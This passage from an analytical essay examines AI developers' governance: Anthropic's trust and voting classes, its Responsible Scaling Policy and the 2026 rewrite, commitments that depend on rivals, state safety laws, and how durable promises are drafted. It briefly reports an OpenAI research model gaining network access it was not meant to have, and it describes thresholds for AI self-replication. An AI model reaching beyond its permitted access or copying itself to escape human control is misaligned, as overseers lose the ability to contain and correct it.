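The staggered terms would matter most if the trust's share had also ended. Suppose a buyer then acquired 60 percent of the votes in a company with seven directors, divided into groups of two, two and three. The buyer could replace at most three directors at the first annual election, and would have to win again a year later to gain a majority. The delay gives the board time to find another buyer or go to court, but a buyer willing to wait could still take control.

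Anthropic told investors that it had planned for the end of Class T to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Even if someone not committed to the mission obtained the trust's share, the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But a vote can remove those provisions. Unless the charter requires more than Delaware's default of a board proposal and a simple majority vote, the buyer in the example could end the company's PBC status after its second election.

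### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would increase as the trust gained board seats, because Anthropic expected to have more experience with the design by then and less need to revise it.

The charter in force before the offering instead allowed stockholders to convert the trust's stock into common stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. From this, loops reasoned that any way of removing the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement. After reading the October filing, the commentator Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' say presumably comes from Class E.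 Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

The charter and the trust agreement set the binding thresholds. The examples below use assumed thresholds to show how much the outcome depends on whether the classes vote separately or together.

Suppose the trust's four directors dismiss Dario Amodei because he wants to release a model they consider dangerous, and the other founders want him back. First assume that overruling the trust requires the approval of Class F and of a majority of Class E, voting separately. If 6,000 employees hold one Class E share each, four founders and 3,001 employees could remove the trust's powers even if every trustee and outside investor objected.

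Suppose instead that Classes F and A vote together and must reach a supermajority. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion together. If there are 12 billion Class A shares in all, the founders' shares give them another 7 percent of the total vote, bringing their total to about 57 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would eventually reduce that total to 51.5 percent.

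| Assumed threshold | Share of other Class A votes the founders need now | Share they would need after giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 22% | 31% |
| 75% | 42% | 48% |
| 85% | 65% | 69% |

With a two-thirds threshold, the founders would need fewer than a quarter of the other votes, and employees who own Class A shares might supply many of them. At 85 percent, the founders would need the votes of most outside investors, who would have their own reasons to support a chief executive who wanted to release a profitable product. The public's best protection is therefore a disagreement between the founders and their staff at the two-thirds threshold, or between the founders and the investors at 85 percent.

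The first example resembles OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when employees had to threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could vote instead. Class E stock has no economic value, but its holders also own ordinary shares, so they gain from a high share price. An employee who joins a rival loses the Class E stock. This keeps competitors out of the vote, but it also excludes people who resigned over safety and joined another laboratory.

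There is still a good case for some way to overrule the trustees. They choose their own successors and cannot lose money on the company's shares, and Hershey's trustees showed that people in that position can serve their own interests. A founding team that got the design wrong would also need a way to correct it. But the people who would benefit most from weakening the trust, including the founders and employees, should not be able to do so by themselves.

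### Deciding to delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn $6 billion in its first six months, and its safety researchers ask for six more months of testing. Anthropic's purpose clause requires it to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must balance that purpose against the stockholders' interest in the $6 billion and the interests of everyone else the decision affects.

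"Responsibly" favors the tests, while "benefit" could favor either side. In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) made the clause more specific by naming five conditions for success:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
2. AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
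5. AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

A director who wants to delay releasing the model can cite the first condition, while one who wants to release it can cite the fourth and add that AI has helped people defend their computers. Daniela Amodei writes in the report's foreword that defenders used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them. The five conditions are not weighted, so they give the directors better terms for debating the decision but don't settle it. They also describe the state of the world, much of which Anthropic does not control. Still, the company plans to publish this report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

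Money will affect the directors' judgment as well. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, with about $71 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. With $117 billion from the share sale, it could afford to lose $6 billion. A smaller company with the same bills might not be able to wait, even if its charter required it to.

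Several groups could object to the decision, but few could change it. The trustees could replace directors who voted for an early release, though probably not before it happened. The founders could replace the three directors they elect. Public investors could sell their shares.

Since Anthropic is now a listed company, stockholders with $2 million of stock can sue over the balancing duty. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares, a tiny fraction of the company. An investor who dislikes the delay could sue, as could one who dislikes the release, but both suits would probably fail under the same lenient standard.

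The trust probably could not bring this suit, since its one share has no economic rights and no market price. Its power to remove directors is a better remedy. People harmed by the model could not sue over the balancing duty, though they might have ordinary claims for their injuries.

Anthropic has already delayed at least one model. In their letter to investors, the founders reserved the right to slow down for safety, even if doing so hurts them competitively. Their example, Vonk reports, is a model they first kept from wide release because it was too good at hacking. This is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue. It is weaker evidence for the legal structure, because management wanted the delay and neither the trustees nor a court had to impose it. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. A company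 selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, but investors who sue over a future delay could quote those passages.

The purpose clause does not specify how dangerous a model must be before the directors have to wait. Anthropic puts such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can rewrite without a stockholder vote.

### Money set aside for the public

Anthropic has made two financial promises that are easier to measure than its purpose. It placed 846.8 million Class N shares in its Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Lichtenberg put the fund's stake at about 5 percent of the company in October, while Vonk gives 6.5 percent after the offering. They may have counted different shares.

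Each of the seven founders has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. At $83 a share, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so each would give about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. Together they would give more than $110 billion.

The fund is the stronger commitment because it already has its shares. A pledge depends on each founder carrying it out, and American courts enforce charitable pledges only in some circumstances, such as when a charity has spent money in reliance on one. A founder who keeps the pledge decides which causes benefit, unless the pledge names them. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to be careful with its technology, and both are worth more if the share price rises.

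A shareholder can give away shares and keep the right to vote them. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies in the October filing that let Dario Amodei vote shares held by two charities. In the combined vote in the example above, such proxies would let the founders keep some of the influence they would otherwise lose by donating shares.

OpenAI gave its Foundation both a large stake and the power to appoint directors. Anthropic separated the two. The fund holds non-voting shares, while the trust can elect directors but has no claim on profits. Anthropic's trustees therefore gain nothing from a rushed release, whereas OpenAI's Foundation could lose its warrant if a release is delayed. But the trustees also lose nothing if they let the company decline, a problem the Carlsberg Foundation's charter sets a minimum holding partly to prevent.

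### Are these the right trustees?

Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 one of the five positions was vacant. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Bernanke is an economist. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and advises the government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment that October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

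None of the four built a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body."

The criticism is fair, though it can be overstated. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. A central banker, for example, has experience resisting pressure for quick gains. But the trustees also have to judge whether those directors are missing a danger, and all the information they need comes from a company whose engineers know much more than they do. They could partly make up for this by hiring technical staff who report only to them, or by filling the vacant position with a safety researcher.

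The trustees' expertise will matter more as the founders leave. For now, the seven founders, who understand the technology, hold most of the general votes, and critics such as Popular AI object that this concentrates too much authority in a small group. Once the founders' share ends, only the trustees will have special power to protect the mission. By then, every trustee will have been chosen by earlier trustees, and stockholders will have no say in the selection unless they first gather enough votes to change the trust.

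## Conditional safety promises that a company can rewrite

A duty to act responsibly doesn't specify when a company must stop, so AI developers have tried to settle this in advance with conditional, or "if-then", promises. If a model reaches a defined capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have named safeguards in place or stop training or releasing the model. The drafters don't have to predict when a model will reach the capability, but they need a test that can detect it and some idea of which safeguards would be enough.

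Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. A model would need level 3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

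The part about copying had a numerical test. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered level 3.

A model can become much more capable between two tests, so Anthropic added a safety margin. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. The tests were meant to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so that the tests trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger them, but it would be tested again at 396, before it reached 600.

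If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training until they were, unless a closer look showed that the test had been too cautious. The company wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" and manage its finances so that it could afford to. It would not treat its own models as safer just because rivals' models were dangerous too. But in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, it might loosen the rules after consulting governments.

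### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it soon did. In the first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, a lapse that Anthropic (2026) lists among several small ones on its page of past versions. In October 2024 the company extended the deadline to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. Williams and Freund add that the new version also widened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

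In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for level 4 before it trained level 3 models. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", saying it had "a defined process" for changes.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the risk from them was small. Later that month it put level 3 safeguards into use for the first time. Each of these changes has a reasonable defense, but in two of them the company relaxed a requirement just after missing it or just before it applied.

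### The February 2026 rewrite

The table compares the last version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before the rewrite (2025) with version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on February 24.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or release models capable of catastrophe without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels" | Some safeguards whatever rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry |
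| Trigger for AI that does AI research | A model that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, with a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| When Anthropic would delay | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready, except when a careless rival was close | If it had a clear lead, or if every close rival had strong safeguards |

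The new trigger for AI research is close to the higher of the two old ones. Anthropic dropped the lower one two weeks after saying that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet it but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

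Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, so it was not a sudden response to that model, although the timing looks convenient. He led the work at Anthropic and had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023.

Under the policy, the chief executive proposes changes together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. The board approves the changes in consultation with the trust, but the trust cannot veto them, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

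### The company's reasons

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) reported that capabilities were much harder to test than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the same tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. The company also judged that some safeguards for later levels were impossible without government help, and it saw little political interest in regulation.

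Another reason Karnofsky gives is honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Competition was the reason that drew the most attention. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

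Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each run an independent 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.6 percent. If one pauses and the others don't change, the chance falls to 7.8 percent. The pause backfires only if it makes the other four more dangerous, for example because they no longer have a careful competitor to match. Each of their risks would have to rise from 2 percent to more than about 2.5 percent. If the company that pauses was more careful than the others, with a risk of 1 percent, the threshold would be about 2.2 percent. So a pause could increase the overall risk, especially if a careful company pauses, but it is very hard to estimate how much a pause would change the other developers' risks.

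### The critics' replies

Karnofsky accepts that the old policy led many people to believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. But Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as adding that people who break promises should be held accountable.

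Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A company that publishes a report admitting high risk but releases the model anyway will not cause the same alarm. They also point out that Anthropic could have made promises that were easy to keep and did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing a very capable model.

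Karnofsky's point about pressure is the most persuasive part of the case for the rewrite, because it applies to any burdensome trigger that the company itself has to judge. Anthropic could have relieved the pressure either by letting someone else judge whether a model had crossed the line or by making the consequences of crossing it less burdensome. It mostly chose the second, though it also added regular public Risk Reports, which outsiders must review in some circumstances.

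Anthropic also added a public list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. One was to build an internal method that could break through its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That supports Karnofsky's view that people work harder toward goals they can reach, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

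### Promises that depend on rivals

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that theirs is safe. Neither condition covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the rewrite. If it goes ahead in such a race mainly because rivals' models are also dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report that explains why.

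OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, contains a related clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements downward. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, had promised that the company would stop competing with a careful rival.

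The conditions are sensible for a single decision but cause problems when several companies reason the same way. Once a model that can help make a biological weapon is available with few safeguards, a second such model adds little danger, because anyone who wants that help can use the first. A third company can then make the same argument about the first two. Each company's safeguards would still be stronger than the careless developer's, but perhaps only slightly.

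A promise that depends on what rivals do is easier to keep because it seldom requires a company to give anything up. Suppose two equally advanced companies each promise to delay their next model once they have strong evidence that the other has adequate safeguards. If neither publishes such evidence, both can go ahead without breaking their word. The promises would help if both companies wanted to slow down and were willing to let others check their work. Karnofsky writes that the upsides and downsides of Anthropic's version are both "pretty low", partly because it is very hard to know what competitors are doing.

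The people at risk need protection most when developers are careless and closely matched. An unconditional promise would cover that case if the company kept it. Anthropic has now said openly that it cannot promise to keep one, so governments at least know not to count on it.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's trigger for AI research was its main remaining test for the most dangerous capabilities, and the company kept rewording it. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases in which AI tools merely kept progress from slowing down. In the changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

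On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold. The company had not observed the required speed-up in its current models. It said it had decided "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment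 is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

A forecast is a good trigger when safeguards take a long time to build. If AI tools have sped up progress by a factor of 1.6 and the company expects a factor of 2 in six months, waiting to observe the factor of 2 would waste those six months. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. METR saw private data, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. A company could also use a forecast to argue that a worrying result will not last.

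The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once honesty had milder consequences. Meeting a threshold like this under the old policy could have forced a pause days before the largest event in the company's history, whereas the new policy did not by itself require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, because investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing. The episode is decent evidence that a company will declare a threshold met when the consequences are mild, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have made the same declaration if the consequences had been serious.

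### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

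The cause was an incident, not a test of the model's capabilities. An incident has some advantages as a trigger. If a model has already reached a network it was not supposed to reach, nobody has to decide whether it could compress two years of progress into one. But an incident happens after the safeguards have failed, and with a more capable model the first incident might do irreversible harm.

The pause is also evidence against the strongest version of the argument from competition. OpenAI stopped work on its best models while its rivals carried on, and was still among the leading developers afterward. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and the old Anthropic policy could have required one of months or years. OpenAI's pause also does not contradict Karnofsky's narrower prediction that no frontier company, acting alone, would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's.

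OpenAI decided when the pause was over. Managers had enough discretion to respond within hours to an event nobody had listed, but also to resume after two days if a competitor had released a better model. Outsiders cannot tell from one pause which kind of decision managers would make next time.

### Scoring promises to the White House

Most evidence about voluntary safety promises comes from single companies, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared sixteen. All had signed eight commitments that the White House first obtained in July 2023. These covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

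The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 statements taken word for word from the text. A company received one point for each statement if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it was doing what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores.

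Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. That commitment had three statements, and the sixteen companies together documented about 8 of a possible 48, an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure published evidence, so they may understate what companies did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to publish details of its defenses against theft. Some signatories also rarely build their own models. But a high score does not show that a company acted because of its promise, since it might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that companies report publicly on what they have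 done, for example after six months.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Two states have begun to add some requirements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they do to reduce the risk. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general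 can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

The state can therefore hold a public benefit corporation to its published safety rules, though not to its mission. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York requires these developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

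Under SB 53, a company may still weaken its own safety framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No official has to find the justification convincing. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects but doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must stop. Anthropic's own notice rule is stricter, since it promises to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

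The legal duty to follow a statutory framework may not apply to the best-known promises. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its obligations under laws such as SB 53. If it broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the attorney general could not sue it for failing to follow the statutory framework. The broader rule against misleading statements also covers what a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a false claim in a Risk Report could still break the law.

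The fines are small compared with what a model can earn. A model that would earn $6 billion in six months brings in $1 million in about 44 minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force a company to hand over documents, which may worry its managers more, but they can avoid a lawsuit by promising less. Anthropic was already moving toward looser wording before the law took effect, and requiring developers to obey their own frameworks gives them all another reason to avoid precise triggers.

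## Writing the clauses

Fear of a lawsuit is a bad reason for a company to write a vague promise. A better reason is to leave some questions to people who will know more, and founders have to decide which questions those are.

### Rules or standards

A rule, such as "test every model for eight weeks", settles in advance what someone must do, while a standard, such as "test every model adequately", leaves that to be worked out later. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, because the person deciding how to act, and later the judge, must each work out what the standard requires.

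Suppose a testing rule costs $500,000 to research and negotiate, plus $10,000 per use, while a standard costs $50,000 to write, plus $100,000 per use. Over two years, a company that releases four models a year would spend $580,000 on the rule or $850,000 on the standard. If new technology forced it to rewrite the rule after one year, the rule would cost $1,080,000. Rules therefore suit decisions that recur often and change slowly, such as reporting incidents, and standards suit rare or unfamiliar ones.

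Kaplow treats how detailed a rule is as a separate choice from whether to use a rule. "Test for two weeks, plus one week for each doubling of computing power" is as much a rule as "test for eight weeks", and it may last longer. He also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, and an engineer can count eight weeks without consulting a lawyer.

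Much of the burden of a standard in a public promise falls on whoever has to prove a breach, often an attorney general with many other cases. A drafter can reduce that burden by adding a specific rule as a minimum, such as a fixed staffing ratio in a promise of good hospital care.

### Guiding principles for the gaps

Some contracts also include principles for events neither side foresaw. *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2023) describes a contract between a health authority on Vancouver Island, Canada, and a group of hospital doctors. As family doctors stopped treating patients in hospital, the group's workload grew, but the authority refused to pay for more hours. Some doctors eventually stopped accepting patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the authority suspended some of their privileges.

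In 2018 the two sides signed a new contract that committed them to loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. It contained nothing about pandemics. When Covid-19 arrived and the number of patients fell by 60 percent, they used these principles to agree that doctors would work shorter hours, and so earn less, but none would lose their job.

In Frydlinger and Hart's model, people who feel cheated retaliate in ways no court can punish, such as withholding cooperation. Suppose extra staff would cost the authority 4 and spare the doctors a burden of 8. A selfish authority refuses, so the two sides together lose 4. The doctors feel cheated of 8, and if they retaliate by costing the authority a quarter of that, the total loss rises to 6. Principles make each side give some weight to the other's interests. If that weight is one third, then under one version of the model's preferences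 the authority provides a third of the extra staff. The doctors think eight ninths would be fair, so they still retaliate, but less, and the total loss falls to about 3.8.

The evidence comes from a handful of business relationships, mostly through interviews with people who had chosen this approach. Frydlinger advises companies on such contracts, though not in the main cases the article describes. The new contracts also came with regular meetings and other changes, which may explain some of the improvement. The approach also takes a lot of time, because the two sides must talk at length before they sign.

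Principles work in this model because a wronged party can retaliate, as the doctors could against an authority that had to meet them every month. The beneficiary of an AI company's benefit commitment is humanity, which cannot withhold its cooperation from the company. Principles are more useful between a company and its guardian. Frydlinger and Hart recommend putting them in the formal contract partly because of the "new sheriff in town", a manager who did not negotiate the deal and may not feel bound by its spirit. Magnum was in that position when it inherited Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's. Frydlinger and Hart concede that an opportunist could also threaten to sue over an ambiguous principle to extract a concession.

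### Definitions that move with the technology

Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to details of the railroad and telegraph system, which were transformative technologies at the time. If drafters describe today's AI in similar detail, their work will probably become outdated just as quickly. They can instead define the technology by what it does and have someone else update how that is measured.

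A clause can refer to a test that an outside body maintains. The drafter must then decide whether new versions apply automatically, a point the Mission Health contract left unclear. Automatic updates keep the promise current but let the outside body change what the company owes. The body may also close, or its test may become too easy to distinguish between models, so the clause should name a replacement or someone to choose one.

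An index or ratio needs less upkeep. Abbe's limit on managers' pay rose with workers' wages without anyone amending it. But a ratio measures only the quantities in it, so a company's share of world profits, for example, does not show whether its models are safe.

A panel can judge inventions that no test anticipated, but its members may disagree or favor whoever appointed them. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced their AGI panel with fixed dates after six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft will now profit mainly as a shareholder, so it needed a clause about AGI less. Fixed dates suit two companies that want certainty, but they are a poor substitute for a panel when the public needs protection from a capability that could arrive in any year.

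### Recorded reasons and a named interpreter

Abbe wrote down why he had chosen many of his clauses, whereas the lawyers in the Mission Health case had to reconstruct the parties' intentions from old emails. A useful record would describe the danger each clause guards against, the wording the drafters rejected, and a few examples of conduct that would comply and conduct that would not. The document itself should allow interpreters to consult the record, because courts often ignore outside evidence when they find the wording clear. Anything people need to enforce belongs in the clause, since a right that appears only in the record may not be enforceable.

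The document should also name an interpreter other than the management it restrains, set a deadline for the interpreter's answers, and require published reasons. An interpreter who can adapt old wording to new facts saves the parties from amending it, but can also read it so loosely that it no longer requires anything. To limit this risk, the document can let the interpreter decide how a duty applies but never waive it.

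### What makes constitutions last

National constitutions provide the largest body of evidence on how long founding documents last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half were gone by age 18, and only 19 percent reached 50. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a similar figure, with half lasting more than 19 years.

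Wars, coups and other crises ended many constitutions, but design mattered too. In the 2007 model, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer where a court could review laws against them, and where a democratic public or its elected delegates had ratified them. Long, detailed texts lasted slightly longer, though Elkins and colleagues had expected the opposite.

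These are correlations, and a country calm enough to accept an easy amendment procedure may be more stable for other reasons. Scholars also dispute how much formal procedures affect the number of amendments, because political custom may matter more. The United States is an exception to most of the pattern. A *Book Review* (2009) of the later work points out that a propertied elite drafted the US constitution, which is short, general and very hard to amend.

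The finding about amendment doesn't mean that companies should make their charters easier to change. Elkins and colleagues call Brazil's 1988 constitution fairly flexible, yet amending it takes three fifths of legislators in two consecutive votes. By default, amending a Delaware company's charter takes only a board proposal and a simple majority of the voting stock, so adopting Brazil's rule would make the charter harder to change.

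A document can stay in force after the promise in it has been removed. In the years before the 2007 study, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia used the amendment procedure to lift their own term limits. Those constitutions count as survivors. Similarly, a company could remove the benefit clause that cost it money and keep the rest of its charter for a century. The data therefore support flexibility in the details of a charter, but not in the clauses that restrain whoever proposes amendments.

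### Amendment in tiers

A charter can make technical details easier to change than core provisions. The board or a panel might update the technical details each year and publish its reasons, while changes to the purpose, the guardian's powers or the amendment rule itself would need much wider consent. The amendment rule should be among the hardest provisions to change, as the vote at LV= showed.

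Delay is another safeguard, and it does little harm when the change is not urgent. In Norway, according to The Local, legislators must propose a constitutional amendment soon after a general election and can vote on it only after the next one. The constitution has lasted more than 200 years, which Ginsburg and Melton credit mainly to its flexibility. A company could require one vote before an annual election of directors and another after it. Outsiders would have a year to object, and the people who proposed the change might not be in office to complete it. The company would need an exception for fast-moving dangers, preferably one that only allows it to tighten safeguards or that expires after a few weeks.

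Requiring an outsider's consent to amendments protects the public only if the outsider would lose something by agreeing. An investor's consent adds little protection when an amendment increases profits. A charity with a claim on those profits has a better reason to refuse, though it might also demand money for approving a harmless change.

### The case against binding successors

Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should not rule the living and that constitutions should expire often, according to the University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007). Founders make mistakes and have prejudices, as Abbe's rule on women and the Hersheys' rule on race show. They also know less about a new technology than the people who will run it in thirty years. Binding those people too tightly can defeat the purpose, because countries unable to amend a constitution tend to replace it, and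 a company with an unworkable charter may move its business to another company.

These are strong reasons not to freeze details, but weaker reasons to let a company release itself from its promise. Jefferson was defending the right of living citizens to govern themselves, but the company did not make its promise to its later directors and investors. If the living should be free to change a benefit commitment, the decision belongs to its beneficiaries or to someone who represents them.

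An expiry date works better on the details of a promise than on the promise itself, because directors can drop a promise that needs renewal by doing nothing. For example, a numerical safety limit could expire after five years, and a stricter default could then apply until the company and its guardian agree on a new number. The stricter default would give the company a reason to negotiate, and the founders would not have to guess the right number for 2045.

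### Standing and information

A promise to the public needs at least two people or bodies with a right to sue, because a single enforcer may lack money, lose interest or come under the company's influence. Enforcers should keep that right even if they are removed from office, and the company should set aside money for legal costs at the start. To prevent the abuse that Frydlinger and Hart describe, the document can forbid enforcers from accepting payment to drop a case.

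They also need evidence. The company should owe them reports by fixed deadlines, not just the "timely information" that OpenAI owes California. The enforcer should be able to inspect records and interview staff without first proving a breach. If the company refuses, the interpreter could presume that the missing evidence is unfavorable to it.

### A promise by formula: the Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies pledge a share of any extremely large future profits to benefit humanity. The brackets work like those of an income tax, but they measure a company's profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

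| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The formula contains no description of AI, so technical change can't make it outdated, and inflation doesn't erode it. The small payments in the second bracket let a company show good faith and test the arrangement before the large ones fall due. A company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it still has a reason to earn more.

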